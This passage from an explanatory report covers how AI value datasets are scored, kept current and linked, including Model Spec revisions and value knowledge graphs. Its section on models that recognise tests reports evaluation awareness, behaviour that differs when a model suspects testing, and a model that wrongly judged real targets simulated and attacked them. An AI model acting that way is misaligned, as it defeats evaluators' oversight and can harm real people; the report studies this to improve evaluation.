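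A single answer for the group also hides its minorities, which is the reason for scoring a distribution of answers. If 70 of 100 villagers prefer response A, a model that always prefers A is 30 percentage points off, while one that prefers A in 70 per cent of runs matches the village exactly. This is useful in a model that simulates the village but strange in an adviser, because whether a villager hears A or B would depend on chance rather than on what that villager cares about. The method also needs many respondents. With four people, as in each combination of country and setting in the study by Shen and colleagues, the standard error on a true share of 70 per cent is about 23 percentage points.

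For disputed questions, the most defensible option is to score a model against the views of a named group, including where its members disagree, because other researchers can check whether those views are recorded correctly. A developer who does this cannot claim to have measured how moral the model is, and still has to justify the choice of group.

### Questions that leak into training

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2 per cent of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely. A model that has memorised the answers to an arithmetic test will score above its real ability. The effect on a value test is harder to interpret, because text that teaches a model the approved answer may also change how the model behaves.

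Tice and colleagues could partly check for leakage because some of their test questions had no matching documents in the training data. Developers can make a similar check by writing new questions about the same values and seeing whether the model scores about as well on them.

Yang and colleagues plan to release their questions, which would let others check the work but also make the questions and reference answers more likely to end up in future training data. Wu and colleagues have each model write new cases, so there are no fixed cases to memorise. However, the 158 principles stay the same, and a developer could train a model to recognise them.

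### Models that recognise a test

A model can notice that a question looks like a test even if it hasn't seen the question before. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

Models can consider the possibility that they are being tested and not act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. The audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

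The effect could be large. Suppose a model gives unfair advice in 1 per cent of the conversations it classifies as likely tests and in 10 per cent of the others. If it flags 96 per cent of test cases as likely tests, the measured failure rate is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.4 per cent. If it flags only 5 per cent of real conversations, their failure rate is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.6 per cent, about seven times as high. Looking only at the test cases it doesn't flag wouldn't help much, because 1,000 test cases would include only about 40 of these, with about four failures.

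A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can also accompany worse behaviour. In the simulated repeats of the hacking incident, as in the original, Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were part of a simulation, and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model treats the situation as simulated in its reasoning. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly believes its targets are simulated can harm real people.

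Static test sets, which use the same questions for every model, are particularly easy for models to recognise as tests. They tend to have numbered options, tidy dilemmas and unusually high stakes, and the training data of later models may include text about them. Replacing the questions removes the familiar wording, but new questions in the same style still look like a test.

A tester needs to measure evaluation invariance, Cheema's term for how far a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. This requires presenting the same task in pairs of cases. For example, a tester could ask for a neutral summary of the wind farm dispute as an exam question, and again during an ordinary session of drafting council letters. If the summaries are fair 95 per cent of the time in the exam and 80 per cent in the drafting sessions, the lower figure is the better estimate of how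 often villagers will get a fair summary. It may still be too high, because the model may have recognised some of the drafting sessions as tests.

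## Keeping value datasets documented and current

Old labels can also make a value test misleading. A label that was right when the annotator gave it can become wrong in four ways, each of which needs a different fix.

| What changes | In the village | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| People's values | Residents care less about landscape than they did, and more about cheap electricity | Ask people again |
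| How people apply a value | Residents care about landscape as much as ever, but no longer think turbines spoil it | Revise the value's definition and relabel the scenarios that use it |
| Who uses the system | Commuters move in and start asking the chatbot about the wind farm | Reweight the old labels and collect new ones from the newcomers |
| The written rules | The developer wants a recommendation where it used to want a neutral summary | Find and review the labels that depend on the rule |

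Value drift covers changes in what people value and in how they apply those values. Even without drift, labels can go out of date when they are used for a new population or when a new rulebook replaces the old one.

### Telling a change of mind from a slip

The most direct evidence on how people's answers change covers only two weeks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and six scenarios came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated scenario around 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They changed their answers more often when each patient had the stronger claim in several respects.

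The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. Some people had begun to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others' choices seemed to vary at random. AI models were 5 to 16 per cent worse at predicting choices for the people whose choices were least stable than for those whose choices were most stable.

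Repeats within a session help to separate a change of mind from a slip, because few people revise their values in half an hour. Suppose people contradict themselves 12 per cent of the time within a session and 18 per cent of the time between sessions. Slips imitate some changes and hide others, so if c is the share of answers that really changed:

0.18 = 0.12 + c × (1 − 2 × 0.12), which gives c = 0.06/0.76 = 0.08

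About 8 per cent of the answers changed, less than half of the 18 per cent that appeared to.

Even a real change in someone's choices may be a poor reason to update a dataset. A person who stops considering how long each patient has waited may have thought the matter over, or may be tired of the task. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but a record of choices can't distinguish the two. A developer could show people both of their answers and ask which one they stand by. Some will have no settled answer, which can also be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks response A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on.

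Two weeks is too short to show how values change over years, and the case for updating value datasets to reflect such long-term change rests mostly on argument. Yeh and colleagues describe most feedback data as a static snapshot, noting, for example, that ideas about inclusivity can shift with culture and law. They suggest starting with long-running opinion surveys and trends in news and social media to learn which values tend to change. That would help a builder decide where to look for outdated labels, but it wouldn't show how many chatbot labels had become wrong.

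### When people apply a value differently

Abstract values are useful because they apply in many places and periods, but this makes their link to any particular action loose. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) give the example of a factory that pollutes a region and also brings it jobs. Its defenders and opponents can both appeal to the good of the community. The paper also argues, without measurements, that a concrete version of a value may work today and be outdated later.

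Context-specific values may go out of date faster than general ones. "Care for nature" may stay on a list for decades, while the judgement that a turbine violates it could change after people have lived beside turbines for five years. Context-specific labels are more useful, but builders who choose them should expect to update them more often.

A builder can detect this kind of change by asking in every round how important landscape is and whether the wind farm would harm it. If the average importance stays at 6 out of 7 while the share who expect harm falls from 70 to 50 per cent, either people are applying the value differently or the facts have changed. Yeh and colleagues point out that answers to questions about politics, law and technology depend on when someone asks. If electricity prices double, for example, more villagers may support the wind farm even though their values and their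 view of turbines are the same. Recording the main facts that annotators had at the time, such as the price, makes changes in the facts easier to spot.

### New users

In the village with two equal groups, 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other preferred response A, so the overall share was 50 per cent. If newcomers join until the first group makes up 70 per cent of the village, the share becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent. The old labels are still correct. The developer only has to reweight them, provided that each record shows its annotator's group and that the newcomers resemble the group they join.

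Reweighting an existing dataset can't add questions that nobody asked when it was collected. Yeh and colleagues cite a finding from PRISM that women and non-binary people discussed LGBTQ+ issues with chatbots more than men did, and that older people were more likely than younger ones to discuss elections and travel. A change in users would therefore probably change both the prompts and the preferred responses. This evidence compares groups at one time, so it doesn't show how quickly any chatbot's users have changed. A developer could check that in its own usage records.

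### New rules

Changes to written rules are the easiest to document, because many developers now publish a model specification, which describes how they intend their models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun publishing these specifications with little independent guidance on how to write them.

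A new rule can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. OpenAI tests its models against its own specification, the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. They expected some of this improvement because the Spec had changed since the older models were trained. OpenAI's companion post, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), calls this effect small.

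Anyone with a model's old responses could measure the effect of a change in grading rules by grading those responses under both versions. Suppose an old model scores 80 per cent under the old rules and 77 per cent under the new ones, and its successor scores 85 per cent under the new ones. The successor improved by 8 points under the new rules, but comparing the published scores would show an improvement of only 5, because the new rules lowered the old model's score by 3.

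External tests become outdated in the same way. *SpecEval* (2025) contains 2,360 prompts based on the specifications that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published by then. It remains a good record of how well 16 models followed those specifications, but anyone using the OpenAI prompts to test a current model first has to check them against the current Model Spec.

### Relabelling on a schedule

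Yeh and colleagues propose collecting preferences for a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, as researchers in information retrieval do with shared test collections. A workable version would go like this:

1. Freeze the prompts, the responses, the instructions and the answer options.
2. Recruit people in the same way each time, and show some items twice in one session to measure slips.
3. Repeat after a set interval and compare the results with the previous round.
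4. Where answers have moved by more than the slips can explain, ask some of the participants why.
5. Relabel the rest of the dataset only for the topics that moved.

Freezing the responses matters because a newer chatbot would write different ones, and people might then prefer B simply because B had improved.

The number of people surveyed determines how small a change in opinion the builder can detect. If about 70 per cent prefer A, and a new sample of 100 people answers each time, the standard error on the change between two rounds is about 6.5 percentage points. With 1,000 people, it is about 2 points. If opinion moves by 2 points a year, even the larger survey would usually fail to detect the change after one year, so a round every two or three years would be a better use of money.

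Asking the same people again measures change more precisely than asking a fresh sample. If 18 per cent of 1,000 people switch their answer in one direction or the other, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points. But it is hard to keep people in a study. In the kidney study, 1,227 people passed the attention checks but only 132 of them completed all five sessions, although the study took no more than two weeks. Losses would probably be worse over several years, and the people who stay may have unusually stable views. A sensible design would combine a returning group with a fresh sample.

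Yeh and colleagues also suggest concentrating on the values that change fastest or matter most. For example, a builder with ten topics and 1,000 labels per round could give each topic 100 labels, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points on a share near 50 per cent. If the builder instead spreads 500 labels evenly and adds the other 500 to two topics that seem to be changing, those two get 300 labels each and a standard error of 2.9 points, while the other eight get 50 each and a standard error of 7.1. The builder then has to weight the topics in any overall average, or the two larger topics will dominate it. The minimum of 50 labels is worth keeping because without it nobody would notice when a supposedly stable topic starts to change.

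Fixed prompts become less useful over time. Once they are public, later models may be trained on them. They also become dated as people settle the disputes they describe. Maintainers can replace a tenth of the prompts in each round, which leaves enough overlap to compare one round with the next.

### Dates, instructions and withdrawals

Dataset builders can compare labels over time only if they record when the labels were collected and what instructions annotators followed. The dataset that accompanies *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* has both. Its 3,603 annotators worked in two waves, the first from 10 April to 5 May 2025 and the second from 19 September. The paper prints their instructions, which were to use only their own opinions and preferences. If annotators in a later wave were told to follow a company's rubric instead, the labels would change, and someone who didn't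 know about the new instructions could mistake the change for value drift.

Annotation instructions change in practice. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports on interviews with experts who work on AI perception systems. One expert described frequently revising the guidelines that clients supplied, and another said that datasets sometimes lack information about how they were annotated. These remarks come from a few people and concern images and sensor data. But revising a guideline probably does more damage in value data, because a later user can't work out the right label by checking it against an image.

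Overwriting a label to correct it makes earlier results impossible to reproduce. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful add-ons to AI agents, avoids this by freezing the version used in the paper. Clarifications to the documentation go in a changelog and leave the data unchanged. A corrected label requires a new release with recalculated results, and new material never goes into the old version. A value dataset could adopt these rules almost unchanged, but it would also need a field recording why each label changed. A label may change because the annotator pressed the wrong button or because people now think differently, and the old label was wrong only in the first case.

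*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand people from long histories of real conversations, documents the withdrawal of some of its data. It isn't a value dataset, but it has the same problem of private material about real people. Its builders withdrew 67 of 1,600 rows (4.2 per cent) and left them out of every count in the paper. They kept an entry for each withdrawn row, with a code for what had gone wrong. In 17 cases, for instance, anonymisation had deleted all the messages that the row depended on.

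Keeping the reasons for withdrawing rows proved useful. The builders had withdrawn nine rows for a fault, but later decided to mark rows with that fault and keep them. Because each row has a code, a reader can see which ones the later rule would have kept. The same approach would work when a villager asks a dataset's builder to remove their opinion about the wind farm. The builder can delete the text and the annotator's details, and leave an empty row with a date and a reason, so that anyone using an older copy knows to delete the same data.

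### OpenAI's reorganised Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version adds guidance on using context, such as earlier conversations, and removes most of the detailed style guidance.

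For dataset maintainers, changes to individual clauses matter more than the new headings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines are the same, and the chain of command, which ranks instructions by their source, is essentially the same. But a lot of text has been moved or reworded, so a program that flagged every altered paragraph would send many labels that are still correct for review. Clause numbers that stay the same when a clause moves would avoid this.

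Some of the changes affect labels. The clause on controlling and communicating side effects used to have root-level authority, so neither users nor developers could override it. It is now a user-level default, which an explicit instruction can override. Labels that depend on the clause need review.

Some guidance is retired without a new rule to replace it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version of the Spec that had a section on being approachable, with a warm and empathetic style as the default. The style is now supposed to adapt to what people prefer. If an annotator chose the warmer of two replies only because that section called for it, the opposite label would be no more correct. The developer should withdraw the pair from training or find out what that user wanted.

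It isn't always clear which clauses are about style. Mowshowitz objects that the cuts included user-level sections on loving humanity and being curious, and denies that loving humanity is a matter of style. The developer can delete labels based on these sections if the sections described a style. But if they described values that the company still holds, deleting the labels would accidentally remove those values from the training data.

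The new Spec also contains a root-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. If the old prompts never raised the issue that a new rule addresses, relabelling them won't cover the rule, so the developer has to write new ones.

### How many labels one clause affects

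OpenAI's published evaluation, which Guo and Wolfe released seven months before the side-effects clause changed, has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, or about 2.6 per clause. If that clause is typical, someone has to review about three prompts. Each prompt has a short rubric defining compliance and sample responses that people have labelled as compliant or not, so the review might take an afternoon.

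Redoing the automatic grading is a bigger job, but it needs no new human labels. The grader is a language model that receives the whole Spec along with each response, so a change to any clause could in principle affect any score. It grades every response five times, and the researchers take the median. Regrading one model's responses to all 596 prompts therefore takes 2,980 scores.

Training data are harder, because there are far more records and they may not show which clause they depend on. Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs and 2 per cent of them involve side effects, which makes 2,000. These figures are invented. The developer trains a classifier to find the pairs. It catches 90 per cent of them, and 60 per cent of the pairs it flags are relevant:

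- Relevant pairs found: 2,000 × 0.9 = 1,800
- Pairs flagged for review: 1,800/0.6 = 3,000
- Judgements needed, with three annotators per pair: 3,000 × 3 = 9,000

Few of these labels will change. Under the new Spec, the right answer can differ only if the user or developer explicitly told the model to disregard side effects. If that happens in 5 per cent of the relevant pairs, 100 labels may need to change, and the classifier finds about 90 of them. Possibly none need to change. According to an AI model that Mowshowitz consulted, the new Spec made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

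Better records would save most of this work. If each pair's record gave the number of the clause it depended on, annotators would review 2,000 pairs without missing any. If the record also showed whether anyone had given an explicit instruction about side effects, they would review only 100, reducing the total from 9,000 judgements to 300.

The estimate is proportional to the assumed 2 per cent, so the developer should measure that figure first. If it is right, a random sample of 1,000 pairs would include about 20 that involve side effects, which is enough to estimate that the whole dataset contains between roughly 1,100 and 2,900 such pairs.

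A larger revision affects a greater share of labels than of clauses, because a label often depends on several clauses. If a fifth of clauses change and each label depends on three clauses chosen at random, about 49 per cent of labels need review (1 − 0.8³). The real figure would probably be lower, since related clauses tend to change together.

A label can also describe behaviour that the model has not yet been trained to show. OpenAI says in its post on the Spec that it usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, and that training may lag behind updates. An evaluator who finds a mismatch therefore needs to know which version of the Spec the label and the model's training were each based on.

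### Datasheets, data cards and Croissant

Three formats are commonly used to record such information. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a list of questions that the dataset's builders answer in prose. The questions cover why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. The maintenance questions cover who looks after the dataset, whether there is a list of errors, and what happens to older versions.

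Data cards, developed at Google, record similar information in structured blocks. A reader can start with a short overview and go on to details such as how the builders chose annotators. Croissant, a metadata format from the industry consortium MLCommons, is for programs as well as people. It describes a dataset's files, fields and version in a standard vocabulary, so software can find and load the data without custom code. An extension for responsible AI adds fields for the labelling process, the annotators' demographics and the maintenance plan.

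All three formats mainly describe a dataset as a whole. A datasheet might show that annotators followed version 2 of the instructions until June and version 3 afterwards, but a developer can find the version 2 labels only if every record has a date or version number. A program can use Croissant metadata to find the column that holds this information, but the builder has to collect it first.

### Legal duties and closed laboratories

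The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Providers must manage how they label and update the data, though the Act sets no interval for relabelling. They must also state what they assume the data measure. This duty suits value datasets because a provider would have to decide whether its preference labels measure values or only which reply people liked. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

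Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, have had a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. For models that were already on the market by then, providers have until August 2027. The summary describes broad categories of sources, so a provider can complete it without explaining who compared pairs of replies or what instructions they were given.

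California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and comes closer to what an auditor of values would want. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. The summary must include when the developer collected the data and first used them and, for labelled data, the types of labels. The law counts fine-tuning and testing as part of training, so it covers preference data. But the summary could still leave out the annotators' backgrounds, how far they agreed and how many labels the developer later changed.

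OpenAI publishes more than these laws require in some respects and nothing in others. Anyone can read the Model Spec and the evaluation prompts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is also asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. But OpenAI states that the Spec doesn't describe its whole training process or every internal policy distinction, and in the October announcement it says only that it is exploring new training methods, with results to follow. Readers can therefore learn from these documents when the rules changed, but not whether OpenAI reviewed any of its preference labels afterwards, or how much its training still depends on them.

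A laboratory could answer much of this without releasing private data. For each new version of its specification, it could publish how many labels it reviewed, changed and withdrew, and why.

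## Recording context-specific values in a knowledge graph

Datasheets and changelogs describe one dataset at a time, but a developer who wants to train a model on several value datasets also has to know how their labels relate. In their 2023 paper on value inference, Liscio and colleagues suggested using a knowledge graph to record qualitative and quantitative relationships between value datasets, to describe how the values from one context relate to those from another. The suggestion is a single sentence in a paragraph on bias and data quality, and the paper doesn't specify which relationships to record, who should add them or how to measure them.

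### Labels with the same name

Two datasets can use the same label for different things. *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera et al., 2022) gives the example of safety, which concerns speed limits and seat belts in a discussion of driving, but distancing and face masks in a discussion of Covid. If a developer pools opinions from both discussions under "safety", someone who wants strict speed limits but no mask rules will look inconsistent.

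The same label can also go with approval in one dataset and disapproval in another. *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) compared tweets about All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter, which annotators had labelled using the same definitions. Words that strongly pointed a classifier towards the label "subversion" included "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter tweets, and "encourage" and "defiance" in the Black Lives Matter tweets. The researchers conclude that subversion is negative in the first set and encouraged in the second. They picked these words by hand, so the example is only illustrative.

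Conversely, two datasets may use different names, such as "autonomy" and "freedom", for nearly the same value. A developer who treats these as separate values has less data for each than one who merges them.

### Triples, ontologies and queries

A knowledge graph consists of triples, each of which links one node, the subject, to another, the object, by a named relation:

- landscape preservation → has broader value → universalism
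- universalism → has broader value → self-transcendence

An ontology defines which kinds of node and relation a graph may contain, and which conclusions a program may draw from them. If the ontology lets a program follow "has broader value" through several links, the program can conclude that landscape preservation falls under self-transcendence, although nobody entered that triple.

A query is a pattern with blanks. For example, "? → has broader value → universalism" returns landscape preservation and any other value with the same link. Most of the graphs below use the same web standards, with RDF for triples, OWL for ontologies and SPARQL for queries.

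Some relations, such as "same as" in OWL, are too strong for linking values. "Same as" means that two names refer to one thing, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. If a builder used it to link the two safety labels, a program would infer that seat belts are a Covid measure. "Close match", a relation from a standard vocabulary for thesauruses, doesn't allow such inferences. Nor does it allow a program to infer a new close match from two existing ones, which is sensible because small differences in meaning add up. For example, autonomy may be close to freedom, and freedom close to a free market, even if autonomy isn't close to a free market.

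### The ValueNet ontology

*That's All Folks* (De Giorgis and Gangemi, 2023) extends the ValueNet ontology, which is a different resource from the ValueNet dataset of labelled scenarios. The ontology has a core module with the basic vocabulary and separate modules for Schwartz's values, moral foundations theory and other theories. Further modules list triggers, which are words and concepts that suggest a value is present in a text. Because each theory has its own module, a developer can link two theories without merging them into one list.

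The ontology treats each value as a frame, meaning a typical situation with roles for the people and things in it. Harm, for example, involves a victim, so the word "victim" can point to harm in a text that never uses the word "harm".

De Giorgis and Gangemi added folk values, such as punctuality, fitness and wealth, which people call values in everyday life but the main theories leave out. They collected more than 350 candidates, mainly from seven web pages, and removed near-duplicates such as "winning" and "victory" by hand, which left more than 300. They linked these to Schwartz's values or moral foundations where they could. Each folk value also has a link to the web page it came from. These links are useful but limited as provenance, because a web list of "core values" shows that somebody wrote the value down, but not who holds it.

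Finding triggers was partly automated. For the folk value "risk", a query returned frames such as running a risk, daring and endangering. A person chose the suitable frames, and another query collected words that evoke them, such as "gamble" and "venture".

### Tying a value to something a program can check

A program can't use a list of words related to fairness to work out whether a decision was fair. McKinlay and colleagues observe that guidelines for AI often describe values in general terms, so developers have to interpret those values for each problem. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) proposes a way to write that interpretation down.

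The value taxonomy has three parts, V = (N, E, I). N is a set of nodes, E is a set of arrows from more general nodes to more specific ones, and I is a function that assigns nodes a number for their importance. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness". Others are properties, which are conditions a program can check. Properties appear only at the ends of branches. A node can have several parents, so equal treatment can fall under both social justice and equality.

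One example is uHelp, an app through which people ask for help and offer it. A group of single parents understood fairness as balanced give and take, so the property was that nobody should ask for help more often than they offer it. (The paper's formula has the ratio of requests to offers the wrong way round, but the text is clear.) This rule would be unfair in a community that supports older people, many of whom only ask for help. Fairness there meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers, which a program can check by comparing the number of tasks each has done.

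A property may also need revising within one community. If the app counted only the times a person was chosen to help, someone who kept volunteering without being picked could lose the right to ask. The app can solve this by counting offers to help instead. In the village, fairness might mean that the households nearest the turbines get the largest discount on electricity, or that every household gets the same discount. A program could check either definition from the bills.

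For a new context, the nodes stay the same and their importance changes. Osman and d'Inverno use a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1 (most important), and require a parent's importance to be an average of its children's. If a meaning doesn't apply, a developer sets its importance to zero, but that zero still counts in the simple average they use. Suppose the volunteers for older people give reciprocity 0 and fair treatment 0.9. Fairness then gets (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45, even though the volunteers care about it a great deal. A developer could avoid this by leaving irrelevant branches out of the average, since the model allows other kinds of averaging.

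### Storing different views of the same value

*A Knowledge Graph of Values across Space and Time* (Ruskov, Dagioglou and colleagues, 2023) presents a graph built for VAST, a cultural-heritage project. The graph covers how people have understood European values in Greek tragedies, seventeenth-century natural philosophy and fairy tales, and how the public understands them now. The researchers object that formal models such as ValueNet treat knowledge as settled and needing only to be represented.

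Their graph ties every relation between values to a time and place, but not the values themselves. It also stores who made a judgement, including details such as age, nationality and mother tongue, and what they were doing at the time. One of its relations is "is in conflict with". If one visitor to a performance of *Antigone* thinks that loyalty to family conflicts with respect for the law, and another disagrees, the graph can record both views without marking either as correct.

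Villagers' views of the wind farm could go into a graph of this kind with few changes. The weak point is how contributions become triples. Some contributions come from mind maps drawn by students, who seldom label the lines between ideas. The researchers record an unlabelled line as meaning only that the two ideas are related. If a student connected freedom and safety because they clash, the graph wouldn't record the clash. The paper describes the design and gives examples, but doesn't test whether the stored relations match what people meant.

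### A graph of four values

The four value names below come from the Covid and energy lists that researchers derived from Dutch citizens' comments. The rest of the example is invented, including the decision each value belongs to.

| Value | Definition | Broader Schwartz value | Context | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| covid:autonomy | People decide for themselves what to do | Self-direction | Lifting Covid restrictions | May 2020 | Public consultation |
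| covid:economic-prosperity | Businesses survive and people keep their jobs | Security | Lifting Covid restrictions | May 2020 | Public consultation |
| energy:freedom | Nobody forces a choice on residents | Self-direction | Village wind farm | June 2026 | Village survey |
| energy:free-market-economy | Companies compete without subsidies | Self-direction | Village wind farm | June 2026 | Village survey |

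Each cell after the first column completes a triple. The first row contains these five:

- covid:autonomy → has definition → "People decide for themselves what to do"
- covid:autonomy → has broader value → self-direction
- covid:autonomy → has context → lifting Covid restrictions
- covid:autonomy → has date → May 2020
- covid:autonomy → has source → public consultation

The prefixes "covid:" and "energy:" keep labels from different datasets apart. If both datasets had a value called autonomy, the graph would have two autonomy nodes until somebody had a reason to connect them.

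A relation between two values needs its own context, date and source. A single triple cannot store these, so the builder represents each comparison as a node.

| Comparison | First value | Second value | Finding | Context | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | covid:autonomy | energy:freedom | Lowest kappa 0.68 | Both decisions | July 2026 | Labelling test |
| 2 | covid:autonomy | energy:free-market-economy | Lowest kappa 0.10 | Both decisions | July 2026 | Labelling test |
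| 3 | covid:economic-prosperity | energy:free-market-economy | In conflict | Subsidy for the wind farm | July 2026 | Residents' meeting |

In the labelling test, one group of annotators applies the definition of autonomy to 100 comments about the wind farm, and another group applies the definition of freedom to the same comments. Both groups say yes to 25 comments and no to 61, and each group says yes to 7 that the other rejects. This gives a kappa of 0.68. The same test on 100 Covid comments gives 0.74. The builder records the lower figure, because two labels may match in one decision and differ in the other.

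The following query looks for labels that are safe to merge. Words that begin with a question mark are the blanks.

```
SELECT ?a ?b WHERE {
  ?test :first ?a ; :second ?b ; :lowest-kappa ?k .
  ?a :has-broader-value ?s .
  ?b :has-broader-value ?s .
  FILTER (?k >= 0.6)
}
```

The query searches for pairs of values that share a Schwartz value and have a kappa of at least 0.6 in a labelling test. It returns only one pair, autonomy and freedom, which are both under self-direction. A free market economy is also under self-direction, but annotators rarely applied it to the same comments as autonomy. The developer can train a classifier on the comments for autonomy and freedom under one label, while keeping the original labels in case the merger is a mistake. A careful developer would label more comments before merging, since the standard error of this kappa is about 0.08 with 100 comments.

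Freedom and free market economy don't appear in the results because nobody compared them. A missing link in a graph like this means the relation is unknown, and a developer shouldn't read it as a difference in meaning.

Another query looks for conflicts over the subsidy:

```
SELECT ?a ?b ?date ?source WHERE {
  ?claim :first ?a ; :second ?b ;
         :finding :in-conflict ;
         :context :wind-farm-subsidy ;
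         :date ?date ; :source ?source .
}
```

A query to the knowledge graph returns two values, economic prosperity and free market economy, along with the date and their source, a residents' meeting. At the meeting, some residents wanted a subsidy because it would bring jobs, and others opposed it because it would distort competition. A developer can then check that the training data include both positions.

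Conflicts between values that are derived from a theory are better treated as suggestions for a person to check. Deriving them from Schwartz's circle, where security and self-direction are in opposing regions, would be quicker, but it would set economic prosperity against all three other values. The conflict with autonomy would often be wrong. During the pandemic, for example, someone who wanted cafés to reopen could appeal to both economic prosperity and autonomy.

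### Measuring how well labels carry over

A developer can also measure a link between datasets by training a classifier on one and testing it on another. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) calls this cross-domain prediction, as opposed to within-domain prediction, where the training and test texts come from the same source.

Liscio and colleagues' cross-domain study used 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US election. Annotators had used the same labels for every topic, marking each tweet as non-moral or with virtues and vices from a set of ten in moral foundations theory. The researchers treated each topic in turn as new and trained the language model BERT in several ways. The table shows BERT's F1 score on the new topic, averaged over the seven topics, with every label counting equally.

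| Training data | F1 on the new topic |
|---|---|
| The six other topics | 0.451 |
| The new topic | 0.467 |
| The six other topics, then the new one | 0.542 |
| All seven topics together | 0.533 |
| None (every tweet called non-moral) | 0.056 |

A classifier that had seen no tweets on the new topic did almost as well on this measure as one trained only on that topic. It did worse when common labels were given more weight (0.648 against 0.731). After training on the six other topics, the classifier needed only 10 per cent of the new topic's tweets to match one trained only on 90 per cent of them. For the village, this could mean labelling hundreds of comments instead of thousands.

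However, training on the new topic also made the classifier worse on the six earlier topics, lowering its average score on them from 0.661 to 0.549. A link in the graph should therefore record which dataset the classifier trained on first.

The 2023 study by Liscio and colleagues introduced Tomea, a method for finding out where two topics differ. Tomea measures how strongly each word pushes a classifier towards each label, then compares these effects for the words that both topics share:

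distance for one label = (Euclidean distance between the two lists of word effects)/(number of shared words)

The method combines the distances for the ten labels into one number for each pair of topics, which could serve as a quantitative link between them. On the same seven topics, this number had a correlation of −0.79 with the classifiers' F1 scores on other topics, so classifiers did better on closer topics. The distances for single labels agreed less well with the judgments of crowd workers, who used lists of influential words to decide which topics were alike. The average correlation was 0.4, ranging from 0.74 for fairness to −0.05 for purity.

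The −0.79 correlation is limited evidence of how a classifier would perform on an unfamiliar topic. Each classifier had trained on the six other topics before its final training on the seventh, so its scores partly reflect what it retained from the earlier training. For the two topics with the fewest moral labels, the correlation was in the opposite direction from the one expected.

The distance formula also favours large datasets. If the effect of every shared word differs by the same amount between two topics, the Euclidean distance grows with the square root of the number of shared words. The formula then divides by the number itself, so a pair of topics with four times as many shared words would get half the distance. The researchers wanted to reward shared vocabulary, but a developer could mistake a difference in dataset size for a difference in meaning.

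A single distance between two contexts can't show that a classifier transfers better in one direction than the other. A classifier trained last on Hurricane Sandy tweets scored 0.880 on Black Lives Matter tweets, while one trained last on Black Lives Matter tweets scored 0.649 on Hurricane Sandy tweets. A graph needs two links for such a pair, one in each direction.

The scores also depend on the classifier. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assembled 16 labelled datasets from four theories of values and found that prompting a large language model worked better than using fine-tuned classifiers across several domains. A low score from BERT may therefore reflect BERT's limitations more than differences between the two datasets. *Do Language Models Understand Morality?* (2024) found that authority, purity and loyalty were hard to predict both for models trained on labelled examples and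 for models without such training. A developer should check how well the classifier recognises purity within each dataset before concluding that it means different things in the two.

### How well the ontologies detect values in text

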